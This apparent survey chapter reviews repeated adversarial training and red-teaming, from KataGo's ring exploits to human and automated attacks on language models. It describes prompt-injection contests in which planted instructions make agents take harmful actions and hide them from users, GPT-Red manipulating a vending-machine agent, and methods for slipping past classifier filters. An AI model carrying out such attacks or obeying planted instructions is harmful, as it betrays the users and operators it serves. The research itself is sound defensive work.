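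The difference is probably due to the size of the two problems. The opening has many variations, but they all begin with nearly the same stones in a corner, and someone can list the important ones. A ring can be almost any size, almost anywhere on the board, around a group of almost any shape. Wu also had KataGo practice openings and other unusual positions far more than rings. About 14% of its self-play games start from special positions, compared with a few tenths of a percent for rings. More practice with rings might have helped, although the nine-round program played 18% of its games against ring attackers and still lost to the next attacker.

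KataGo's other lasting repairs also concern things that a person can define exactly. For example, one hand-written routine gives the network the number of liberties of each group, and another works out ladders. KataGo still misjudged rings, so the network evidently does not always use the information it receives.

### A few bugs or an endless supply

This record could mean that KataGo has a few stubborn bugs that more rounds of repair would remove. Almost every reliable attack used rings of stones, called cyclic groups. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an article about the study, KataGo's developer, David Wu, notes that this includes the atari attack and the attack on the transformer. The gift attack was different, but it worked only against a limited search and stopped working after Wu added positions from it to KataGo's training. The repairs also seem to have left attackers with fewer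 options. The retrained attacker of December 2023 built nearly the same shape inside its ring every time, which suggests that few others still worked.

Over the nine rounds, repairing the program took 282 GPU-days of training, while training the attackers took 5,114, 18 times as much. If someone found a way to produce varied attacks with much less compute, a developer could run hundreds of rounds. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program.

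The other possibility is that there will always be another exploit, and each repair only moves the weakness. A comment under *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* compares this to squeezing a balloon. The three attacks built on earlier ring attackers took less further training each time (1,155, 1,098 and 293 GPU-days) and won more games at 4,096 visits (47%, 65% and 75%). If KataGo were running out of ring weaknesses, each new attack should have been harder to find than the last. In 2023, Wang and colleagues guessed from their training curve that winning 90% of games against the May 2023 network might take about 10,000 GPU-days.

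These training figures are not strictly comparable. The networks had different designs, and the researchers think the 1,098-day attacker lost time to a slow training schedule and some bad luck. Still, the figures show no sign that KataGo was running out of exploitable weaknesses after 17 months of repairs.

The evidence fits best with one broad weakness that takes many forms. A person can answer every ring attack the same way, by noticing the ring and capturing the group inside it in time, so someone who has learned to beat one attack can almost certainly beat them all. The networks seem to have learned each shape partly on its own, so a repair for one carried over poorly to the next. Wu had described the failure correctly and chosen contrasting examples with care, but the networks did not learn the general rule from them. A developer may therefore need many repairs for what looks like one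 kind of failure.

Nobody knows whether 90 rounds would succeed where nine did not. To find out, someone would have to train each new attacker in the same way, to the same win rate, and see whether the compute needed rises steadily from round to round. Tseng and colleagues also suggest trying other training methods, including leagues like AlphaStar's, and testing programs that keep learning while an attacker studies them.

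KataGo has changed since these tests. In May 2024, its developers uploaded the first of a larger and stronger series of networks, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack it because their software could not yet run it. A later release added experimental support for training transformers. No attack on the networks of 2025 or 2026, successful or failed, appears to have been published, so it is unknown whether the newer networks still lose to rings. The attacker that beat the May 2024 network that the researchers did test was still improving when they stopped training it.

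## Training language models on failures that people wrote

KataGo's developer could add ring positions to the program's training and let it learn from the game results which moves worked. A language model that misreads a sentence has no game result to learn from, so people have to supply both the failure and the correction. In adversarial data collection, one person writes inputs until the model makes a mistake, other people confirm the mistake, and the developer trains the model on the results. The process then repeats with the new model. Researchers tried this on reading tests before developers used human-written attacks to train models against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

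### How a round works

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used a task called natural language inference. The model reads a passage and a statement, then decides whether the passage makes the statement true, makes it false or leaves the matter open. Each round went as follows:

1. A paid writer received a passage and one of the three answers, and wrote a statement for which that answer was correct. The writer saw the model's answer at once and kept trying until the model was wrong or the tries ran out (five in the first round, ten after that).
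2. Two other people checked each statement that the model got wrong. If they disagreed, a third person broke the tie.
3. The researchers trained a stronger model on the new statements, including those that the old model had answered correctly, along with their earlier data.
4. Writers began again with the stronger model and new passages.

One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. A person wrote a statement about the passage, saying that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The passage implies this, but the model classified the statement as neither implied nor ruled out.

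The checking step removed about half of the model's apparent mistakes. In the second round, the model disagreed with the writer on 16.6% of statements, but other people confirmed that the model was wrong on only 8.1%. The confirmed mistakes were much more useful for training than the unconfirmed ones.

The model became harder to beat. The table covers passages from Wikipedia, which all three rounds used.

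| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements with a confirmed mistake | 18.3% | 8.1% | 6.9% |
| Average tries per confirmed mistake | 3.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Average minutes per confirmed mistake | 3.3 | 5.9 | 5.6 |

Some of the improvement after round 1 came from a change of model, since the researchers replaced BERT with the stronger RoBERTa.

Training on one round's statements did little to improve a model's score on the next round's test. BERT is the clearest example, because the writers in rounds 2 and 3 were attacking RoBERTa. Training BERT on the first round's statements raised its score on the second round's test only from 28.9% to 32.6%, about what guessing would achieve. Adding the second round's own statements raised it to 45.2%. On the third round's test, BERT scored 33.4% before training on that round's statements and 46.1% after. The small gains are partly by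 design, because the writers in each round looked for failures that the previous round had not fixed, as a real attacker would.

### One round or twenty

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested whether adversarial data is better than ordinary data. They asked 741 people to write questions about short Wikipedia passages and mark the answers in the text. They randomly assigned each person to try to fool BERT, try to fool another model called ELECTRA, or write without a model. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions, and those trying to fool a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

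The researchers then trained several models on either adversarial or ordinary questions, using equal numbers of each. On an older set of adversarial questions, RoBERTa got 21.9% exactly right after training on questions that had beaten BERT, and 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. On 12 datasets from other sources, training on ordinary questions usually worked better. BERT scored significantly higher with it on nine of the 12, and by more than ten points on six of those. One exception was DROP, a dataset whose own writers had worked against a model, where training on adversarial questions often helped.

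The bonus skewed what people wrote. BERT was probably good at questions about dates, so writers had little reason to ask them. Only 50 of the 1,130 questions that had beaten BERT began with "when", compared with 148 of 1,130 ordinary questions, so a model trained on the questions that had beaten BERT got less practice at a common kind of question. Models usually did better after training on a random sample of all the adversarial writers' questions, including those that hadn't beaten BERT, than after training only on those that had. A developer who keeps only the questions that beat a model may therefore discard useful data.

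Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that one round of data collection was too few, and ran 20. To make this affordable, they used only ten paragraphs of text and collected 550 statements per round from each of three groups. One group wrote without a model, one tried to fool a model that never changed, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Eight experts wrote 1,000 test statements about the same paragraphs without seeing any model's answers.

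For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the best results on the experts' test. By round 20, the model trained on statements people wrote to fool the updated model made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data. It scored 84.4%, while people scored 93.2%.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round of adversarial data, and Wallace and colleagues also found that ordinary data was better early on. The experts' test covered the ten paragraphs used in training, whereas Kaushik and colleagues tested on unfamiliar text. When Wallace and colleagues tried two outside datasets, 20 rounds of adversarial data gave about the same score as the other two kinds of training.

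The number of rounds can't explain everything, because by round 20 even the statements written against the unchanging model had become better training data than the ordinary ones. The amount of data per passage probably mattered too. Wallace and colleagues had about 700 checked statements per paragraph, while the BERT training sets in the other study had about three questions per passage. A few hard questions may leave out most of what a reader needs to know, but hundreds will cover much of it, including the easy parts.

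### Measuring a repair in minutes

Some systems need to be far more reliable than a test on ordinary inputs can measure. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) treated every failure on a harmless task as a catastrophe. One language model continued short stories, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. On ordinary stories, the first version of the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. Later versions missed 2 or 3, so this test could not show whether adversarial training had helped.

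The researchers therefore measured how long contractors needed to write a description of an injury that the classifier would miss. They had trained the classifier on examples contractors wrote by hand, paraphrases by GPT-3, and examples contractors wrote with a tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier and suggested replacements.

| Average minutes per successful attack | Before adversarial training | After |
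|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 | 44 |
| With the tool | 13 | 26 |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure, but a contractor with the tool could still find about 18 in an eight-hour day. These figures are for a fairly lenient setting of the classifier. The researchers could make it much stricter without making the stories worse, because the system could discard a doubtful continuation and write another. This is an easy fix when a system can try again, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would annoy its users.

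The remaining failures also seemed milder. In a sample of ten attacks on the final classifier, the worst only implied that a character's father had died. But the contractors' way of searching had made the classifier look safer than it was. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they got descriptions of direct injuries past the classifier, partly because they searched differently from the contractors.

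### Attackers who adapt

By 2025 many researchers had published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, often reporting attack success rates close to zero. They had usually tested these defences on fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs that nobody had adjusted to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 of these defences with methods that used feedback from the defended system to improve the next attempt. They succeeded in more than 90% of cases against most of the defences.

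Three of the defences consisted of training a model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed in 100% of the test cases. StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, also failed in every case tested. The third was MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 model with extra training against prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues ran the same tests on the original model, which makes it possible to see what the training achieved:

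| | Original Llama 3.3 | MetaSecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios where the fixed attack worked | 35% | 5% |
| Scenarios where the adaptive attack worked | 100% | 96% |
| Median tries before the adaptive attack worked | 14 | 37 |

After the training, the adaptive attack still worked almost every time, but it needed more than twice as many tries. Ziegler and colleagues measured a similar doubling, in minutes rather than tries. A developer who saw only the first row would think the training had removed six sevenths of the problem.

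A model can also do well on the replay test without any added defence. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, but the adaptive attack worked in 75% of scenarios.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who did not know which defences they were facing. People and the automated search both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69% within 800 tries. The comparison favours the people, since many of them worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

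The study tests whether an attacker with plenty of computing power can break a defence, not how much it would cost a criminal to do so. A defence that fails this test may still stop casual attackers. Nasr and colleagues make this point about filters, which they consider useful but limited.

### A contest against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger contest, held in late 2025, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in emails, files and web pages that an AI agent would read. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of this. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

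All 13 models failed on some attempts, with failure rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But at least one attempt succeeded against Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini in all 37.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a difficult science test, but attacks on Gemini worked almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability, which is encouraging for developers who want to fix these failures through training.

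For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts. Participants may have kept finding new weaknesses at a steady rate, or they may have kept changing a few words of attacks that already worked. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so these reworded attacks would have counted as separate successes.

To see whether attacks carried over between models, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 0% of the time and on Claude Sonnet 4.5 1% of the time. A developer of a strong model will therefore probably learn little from a large collection of attacks on weak ones. The few dozen attacks that worked on the strongest model are likely to be more useful, both to its developer and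 to other developers.

The rates are an upper bound in some respects, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, and the organisers asked companies to turn off their additional filters. The models are also a year old. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, failed on 16% of the rerun attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is a clear improvement but only on a replay test.

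### Why the model learns the style

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 emails containing planted instructions, and 900 of the instructions are in capital letters. The developer trains an assistant on most of the emails and keeps the rest for testing. If the assistant learns only to ignore anything in capitals, it will resist about 90% of the attacks in the test, because the test emails come from the same collection. But it will resist no attacks in ordinary type, and it will ignore legitimate messages in capitals.

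The developer wanted the assistant to learn that instructions in an email carry no authority. But training rewards any rule that gives the right answer on the examples, and the rule about capitals is easier to learn. A few thousand attacks written by people are likely to allow many such shortcuts, because people reuse techniques that work.

In the contest data, Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one person, that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Each of the next three such groups also came from a single person. The most successful strategies differed between agents that write code, agents that operate a computer screen and agents that call other software, so attacks collected from one kind of product may be a poor guide to another.

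Nie and colleagues also measured directly how far training depends on particular writers, by keeping some writers' statements out of the training data and using them only for testing. Before training on the new data, RoBERTa did about equally well on these writers' statements (33.7%) and on the test set as a whole (32.8%). After training, it scored 49.7% on the unseen writers and 53.7% overall, a difference Nie and colleagues call negligible. But the score rose by 16 points for unseen writers and 21 points overall, so about a quarter of the improvement did not carry over to new people, even though these writers, unlike attackers, were not trying to avoid what the model had learned.

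### More rounds and more varied writers

One reply is that these collections were too narrow and developers can widen them. The 20-round experiment is the best evidence for this. The statements people wrote against the regularly updated model contained the most distinct word pairs and were the least similar to one another. Their sentences also became more complex from round to round, unlike those in the other two groups. The statements written against the unchanging model were the most similar to one another. A writer who has found a trick that works can keep using it until retraining stops it from working, which would explain the similarity.

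The writers in *Adversarial NLI* also changed their methods. In the first round, 38% of the mistakes that the researchers analysed involved numbers, such as working out an age from two dates. By the third round, less than 20% did, and more of the mistakes depended on word meanings or on what a sentence implied. Data from later rounds improved the model more than the same amount of data from earlier rounds.

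Using different people helps too. The researchers who attacked the story classifier found injuries that the contractors had missed. Payment can also encourage variety. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest that gave more points for shorter attacks, so people had a reason to keep experimenting after their first success.

New rounds of attacks are not very expensive. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the contest against 13 models, offered $40,000 in prizes, or less than $5 for each successful attack. For the earlier contest with 1.8 million attempts, Gray Swan (2025) reports $171,800 in prizes and 62,000 successes, or less than $3 each. These figures understate the cost of each distinct attack because they count near-copies separately, and they exclude the cost of running the models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the newer contest had taken place six times by August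 2026, and a three-week public bounty on the same kind of attack followed. Gray Swan gives each company the attacks on its models, so developers can retrain between rounds.

In June 2026 the programmer Simon Willison wrote that leading developers' training against prompt injection seemed to make these attacks much harder. But Willison (2026) still advised against using a model where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts do not rule out success by a more sophisticated one. By the 3/n rule, that many failures put the success rate of similar attempts below 0.05%.

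None of these studies shows how much of the problem more rounds would remove. After 20 rounds on only ten paragraphs, the best model in the experiment still made more than twice as many errors as people did, and its progress was levelling off. KataGo still lost to a new attacker after nine rounds. To find out for language models, someone would have to train the same assistant on successive contests and test each version against new attackers.

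People may also be too slow to supply enough attacks. Contractors using the tool took 26 minutes per successful attack, so 10,000 would take more than 4,300 hours, and many would be out of date once the developer retrained the model. Nasr and colleagues note that adversarial training in image recognition gave meaningful protection only when a program searched for new attacks throughout training, and then only against the kinds of attack it searched for. Such a search needs an automated attacker, like the one in *GPT-Red*.

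## When trained attackers take over the search

People find failures slowly, and every change to a system can make their last search outdated. A game studio, for example, has to test its computer-controlled characters again after each update. Developers have therefore begun to train programs to search for failures. These programs can search continuously, but people still have to decide what counts as a success and keep the program from finding the same failure every time.

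### Twenty runs, two tricks

In Electronic Arts' ice hockey game NHL 26, a program controls the goalie. If one kind of shot nearly always beats it, players can use that shot in every match, so playtesters spend hours before release trying to score in odd ways. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) describes RAID, a method that trains programs to help playtesters.

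Each program controls one forward, who skates in alone against the goalie. The program uses the same controller buttons and sticks as a human player and can act only once every five frames, so a person should be able to copy whatever it finds. It earns a reward for each goal, and smaller rewards for moving the puck closer to the net and for taking promising shots.

Ordinary reinforcement learning kept finding the same two weaknesses in the goalie. When Fuchs and colleagues ran it 20 times from different random starting points, nine runs ended with a snapshot from the left of the goal and 11 with a backhand from the right. This is expected, because the training is supposed to find whatever scores best. To find a third weakness, the studio would first have had to repair the goalie against these two shots and then train again.

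RAID takes away the reward instead:

1. Train a scorer until it scores 90% of the time or stops improving.
2. Let it score 100 goals, then record its most common type of shot and the average position it shoots from.
3. Train a new scorer that earns nothing for using the same type of shot within 2 metres of that position.
4. Repeat, adding each new strategy to the list if it scores at least 10% of the time.

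On a single PC, ten rounds took 14 hours and produced ten strategies, including the two from the ordinary runs. A separate 30-round run took 48 hours and produced 19, but only three came from the last 11 rounds.

When Fuchs and colleagues showed their first results to the game's development team, six of the strategies matched exploits that playtesters had already found by hand. Those exploits still worked in the old version of the game that the researchers used, so this was a fair test of whether RAID can find what people find. It does not show how much RAID misses, because the researchers do not say how many other exploits the playtesters knew about.

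Human experts had to decide which strategies were exploits. A shot that often scores may exploit a fault in the goalie or be exactly what the designers wanted, and the reward is the same either way. People also chose the 2-metre rule, which had gaps. One scorer shot from two places depending on where it started, so about a third of its shots fell outside the forbidden circle, and later scorers could still earn rewards for similar shots. Other scorers got the puck into the net without shooting, and the software at first missed these strategies because it recorded only shots.

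RAID also cannot confirm that an exploit has been fixed. The two runs found similar but not identical strategies, so a later run may miss an exploit that still works. Rerunning the old scorer is not enough, because a slight change in how the goalie moves can make the scorer fail without removing the weakness. A playtester has to try the old exploit by hand.

### What people find in fighting games

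People can still find simple exploits in programs that have practised against many opponents. Ding's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), compares five ways of training a program to play Street Fighter, including a league like AlphaStar's. New exploiters trained against the best programs from each method won between 88% and 100% of their games, including 94% against the league-trained programs. Human players also beat the programs fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as staying on the defensive and kicking low at the right moment.

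Ding does not report how many games the humans played. The experiments probably date from 2024 and ran on one server with eight graphics processors, so they are weak evidence of what a large company could train today. They do show how the exploiter and the human complement each other, since the exploiter gives the developer a win rate and any number of recorded games, while the human can give a one-sentence description that someone else can test.

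Pokémon battles follow the same pattern. *VGC-Bench* (2025) reports a program that won games against a player who had qualified for the world championships. Strong players could still adapt and beat it if they played it enough times in a row, and trained exploiters won almost every game against the strongest programs in the study.

A trained attacker can also miss attacks, because it learns only from what it happens to try. *FootsiesGym* (2026) describes a simple fighting game in which one special attack requires a player to choose an attack action 15 times in a row and then release it while moving. A person who has read the instructions can try this in the first match, but a program that chose an attack action at random half of the time would manage 15 in a row only about once in 33,000 tries. The trained programs almost never used the move, apart from one that learned it briefly and then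 stopped using it.

### An attacker for language models

In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, an automated red-teamer for language models. OpenAI started with a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained it mostly to find prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues say the training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models, which makes it the largest published safety training run.

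A practice round begins with an ordinary task, such as answering a question from the web. The training software pauses the defending model just before it reads something that an outsider could have written, such as a search result or an email. The round then goes as follows:

1. The attacker receives a goal, such as getting the defender to send out simulated private data. It may edit only that one item.
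2. It tries drafts on the defender, sees what the defender does, and revises them.
3. It submits a final version, and a mixture of ordinary programs and language models checks that the attack keeps to the rules.
4. The defender continues its task with the final version in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if its attack was valid and achieved the goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the planted text and finishing the user's task.

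The validity checks matter because an attacker will exploit the grader if that is easier than exploiting the defender. In direct prompt injections, attackers often won by finding ambiguous cases where a harmless request led the defender to technically break a rule. In practice rounds for jailbreaks, the attacker could have supplied the forbidden material itself and asked only for a translation. The checks reject such attempts because a real user would learn nothing new from the answer.

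#### Why one defender is not enough

In early experiments with one defender, the attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks, much as the hockey programs settled on two shots. Suppose a trick always works on one defender and never on eight others. An attacker that faces only the first defender earns the full reward with this trick and gains nothing by finding another. If it faces all nine equally often, the same trick earns only a ninth of the possible reward, so to earn more, the attacker has to find what each defender is weak against.

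Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine different defenders, then tested the attacks made for each one on the other eight. The attacks did not always work on the other defenders, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor them. RAID gets its variety from a distance in metres, and Fuchs and colleagues leave open how to measure similarity between text strategies. Training against many defenders produces variety without such a measure.

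It also helps if the defenders keep learning. The attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist its current approach, and rose again when the attacker found a new one. Later versions of the attacker were nearly always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, so the training did not go in circles as self-play can. Attackers trained against a fixed defender became good at beating it but did worse against others.

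#### Compared with human red-teamers

To compare GPT-Red with people, the researchers took scenarios from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, removed the human attacks, and had programs write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human contestants without testing its drafts, and much better when it could test them. GPT-Red did best by a wide margin, although it had not trained on these scenarios. But it had the advantage of long practice against OpenAI's models, while the contestants had divided their efforts among 13 models from several companies.

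Wallace and colleagues warn that people may find new scenarios or whole kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider. People also chose what it should attack and what the attack should achieve. In one trial, they had it attack a vending machine business run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. They gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to have the agent order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red achieved all three.

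### Three scores for one model

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and then tested the model's resistance to indirect prompt injection in several ways.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old human attacks | People in the 2025 contest | All resisted |
| New automated exercise | GPT-Red, writing new attacks on GPT-5.6 in similar scenarios | Under 4% succeeded |
| Held-out attacks and tasks | GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and kinds of task left out of training | 50% to 89% resisted |

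The old human attacks are a replay test, since people wrote them for other models and nobody adapted them to GPT-5.6. The automated exercise is harder, because GPT-Red could try drafts on GPT-5.6 and revise them. But GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so the exercise didn't test it against an unfamiliar attacker.

OpenAI deliberately made the held-out tests difficult. It ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had beaten a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also excluded from training one collection of tasks from each area, such as web search, and every task in which an agent writes software. Some of the test cases are ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so even a perfect model might not score 100%. Still, someone deciding whether to let GPT-5.6 work unsupervised on files from strangers would learn more from these scores than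 from its perfect record against old attacks.

The 4% is also a rate per attempt, so an attacker with 17 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. But the exercise left out the additional safeguards that OpenAI builds into its products, so real attackers should do worse.

KataGo's repaired networks lost to attackers that had trained against them, which suggests a similar test for GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could adapt its drafts to GPT-5.6, but its training had used only models up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI could continue GPT-Red's training against the finished GPT-5.6 and measure how far the 4% rises. Still, the training clearly helped, since GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of one difficult class of direct prompt injections and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

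### Filters around the model

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and add separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic built such filters to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow, such as explaining school chemistry, and the kinds to block, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training wrote example requests and answers for each kind. The researchers had these examples translated, reworded and disguised, and added new attacks that a language model wrote from descriptions of known jailbreaks. If someone finds a kind of content that the filters miss, the company can add it to the list and generate more examples.

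The researchers trained two filters on this data. The first reads the user's request, and the second reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. In a sample of red-teamers' attempts, a model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers 14% of the time. Adding the first filter reduced this to 2%, and using both reduced it to 0.5%.

The prototype that nobody beat in Anthropic's first bounty refused about 44% of the traffic on its chat service, far too much for a real product. A later version, trained to block chemical weapons information, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points but needed 23.7% more computing power than the model alone. It blocked over 95% of the jailbreaks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without filters.

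The bounty also exposed faults outside the filters. Many of the highest-scoring reports relied mostly on exploiting the grading program, either by rewording a question until it sounded innocent or by getting very long answers that scored points because of their length. One report seemed to have obtained answers to all ten questions, but it depended on a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after the output filter had flagged the answer. As with OLMo at DEF CON, the fault was in how the parts were connected.

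#### The second version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses that Anthropic found in further testing. A user could scatter pieces of a forbidden request through harmless text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. Both methods worked because neither filter saw the whole exchange. Such attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Under two attacks of this sort, its accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% and 32%.

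The researchers replaced the two filters with one that reads the question and the answer together. This took 50% more compute to run, so they put a lighter filter in front of it that passed on only the suspicious exchanges. In the final design, the first filter uses numbers that the model already computes while writing its answer, so it adds almost no compute. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger filter.

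In the table, a jailbreak counts as serious if it got answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Serious jailbreaks found | Running cost (old design = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
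| Small filter, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Check inside the model, then a filter | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The redesign saves a great deal of compute, but its gain in security is less certain because red-teamers found so few serious jailbreaks. If the final design were no more secure than the old one, they would be expected to find about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the first paper. But their own rebuilt copy of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of that drop did not come from the redesign.

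Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final design in about 1,700 hours of red-teaming. That is encouraging, but nobody found one in the bounty for the design with two filters in a row either. Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks for that design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Patching within a day

A filter is quicker to retrain than a large model, so a developer can also use it to respond to new attacks as they appear. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed accepting that some jailbreaks will get through and trying to block each new kind soon after it is first seen.

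They tested the idea with six known kinds of jailbreak on three models of the time. They took one successful example of each kind, had another language model write 1,000 imitations with different forbidden goals, and trained an input filter on the imitations and harmless requests. The success rate of new attacks of the same kind fell by 99.6%, and that of variants by 93.6%. Much of this drop came from the imitations. When the filter was trained on only the original examples, 12% of all attacks still worked, compared with 1.3% when the imitations were included.

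However, Peng and colleagues had chosen the variants beforehand, and no attacker studied the patched filter to find a way around it. They also say that fast patching is enough only if the company notices a new jailbreak early, patches it before many people use it, and can tolerate the failures that happen in the meantime. It can tolerate a few rude answers for a day, but it may not be able to tolerate even one set of instructions for a weapon.

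By 2026, Sangfor, a Chinese security company, was using a similar process to update the filter it sells to banks and other businesses (Ming, Chen and colleagues, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, 2026). Sangfor's staff confirm each new threat and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and the system retrains the filter. It releases the new version only if it handles the new threat well and has not become much worse at any earlier one. The whole process takes 16 to 24 hours, whereas staff used to need 40 to 90 hours of work. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and then handed it to the staff.

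The researchers followed six of these threats closely. The table shows the filter's score on each one. A score of 100 would mean no missed threats and no false alarms.

| Threat, in order of repair | Original filter | Just before its own patch | After its own patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks in classical Chinese | 73 | 73 | 97 |
| False claims about territory | 22 | 25 | 99 |
| False claims that could cause injury | 61 | 70 | 99 |
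| Help with gambling | 52 | 60 | 99 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 84 | 87 | 98 |
| Jailbreaks in mathematical notation | 58 | 69 | 97 |

Every patch worked and kept working after later updates, but the patches did little to prepare the filter for the next threat. Five patches raised its score on mathematical notation by 11 points, and the patch made for that threat raised it by another 28. Such weak transfer is unsurprising for new subjects, since learning about territorial claims doesn't teach a filter to recognise gambling. It is more surprising for the jailbreaks, because they all disguise familiar requests. KataGo similarly learned each shape of ring partly separately from the others.

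Sangfor's tests used real traffic and published attacks, not an attacker trying to beat the latest patch. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a filter that stopped nearly every attempt by a fixed attack failed in about one case in three once the attacker could adapt. Other projects try to keep up with attackers by taking people out of the process. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a filter that searches for newly published collections of jailbreaks every week or month and adds the popular ones to its records, which cannot help against unpublished attacks. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a filter against an automated attacker that keeps developing new strategies. The filter caught 95% of unsafe material on nine benchmarks, but these were fixed tests that did not measure how well it handles an attacker who adapts to it.

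Ming and colleagues deliberately kept a human check instead of letting their system start an update by itself whenever it detected unusual traffic. Without the check, an attacker could send in misleading examples and have the filter learn from them.

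## Racing simulators, robots and driverless cars

A developer can run a hundred thousand attacks on a chat filter without hurting anyone. Failures are harder to study once a system has to move among people. A crash in a racing game hurts no one, but a human judge has to decide who caused it. A table-tennis robot needs a human opponent for every real rally. A driverless car that passes a stopped school bus puts children at risk, so nobody can repeat the failure just to study it.

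### Fair driving in Gran Turismo

Gran Turismo Sport is a PlayStation racing game with realistic physics. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how Sony's AI researchers trained a program, GT Sophy, to race in it. They rewarded it for progress along the track, and within a day or two it was faster than 95% of human players. On July 2, 2021, three of the world's top drivers tried and failed to beat its lap times.

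In the team contest, four copies of GT Sophy raced four of the best Japanese players and lost 86–70. Teams scored points by finishing position in three races, and the last race counted double. In the rematch on October 21, GT Sophy won 104–52.

Between the two contests, the researchers revised the training, enlarged the neural network, adjusted some of its inputs and rewards, and gave it a better mix of opponents. Because they made these changes together, the result can't show which one mattered most. But they also tested some of the choices separately by training versions of the program without them.

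The choice of opponents mattered because self-play works badly in racing. In Go, an opponent's mistake helps the other player, but in a race, a human may brake slightly early for a corner, and a program that has only followed copies of itself will hit the car from behind and be penalized. GT Sophy therefore also trained against older versions of itself and the game's slower built-in drivers. Versions that trained against only the built-in drivers became too aggressive, while versions that trained against an aggressive opponent became less competitive.

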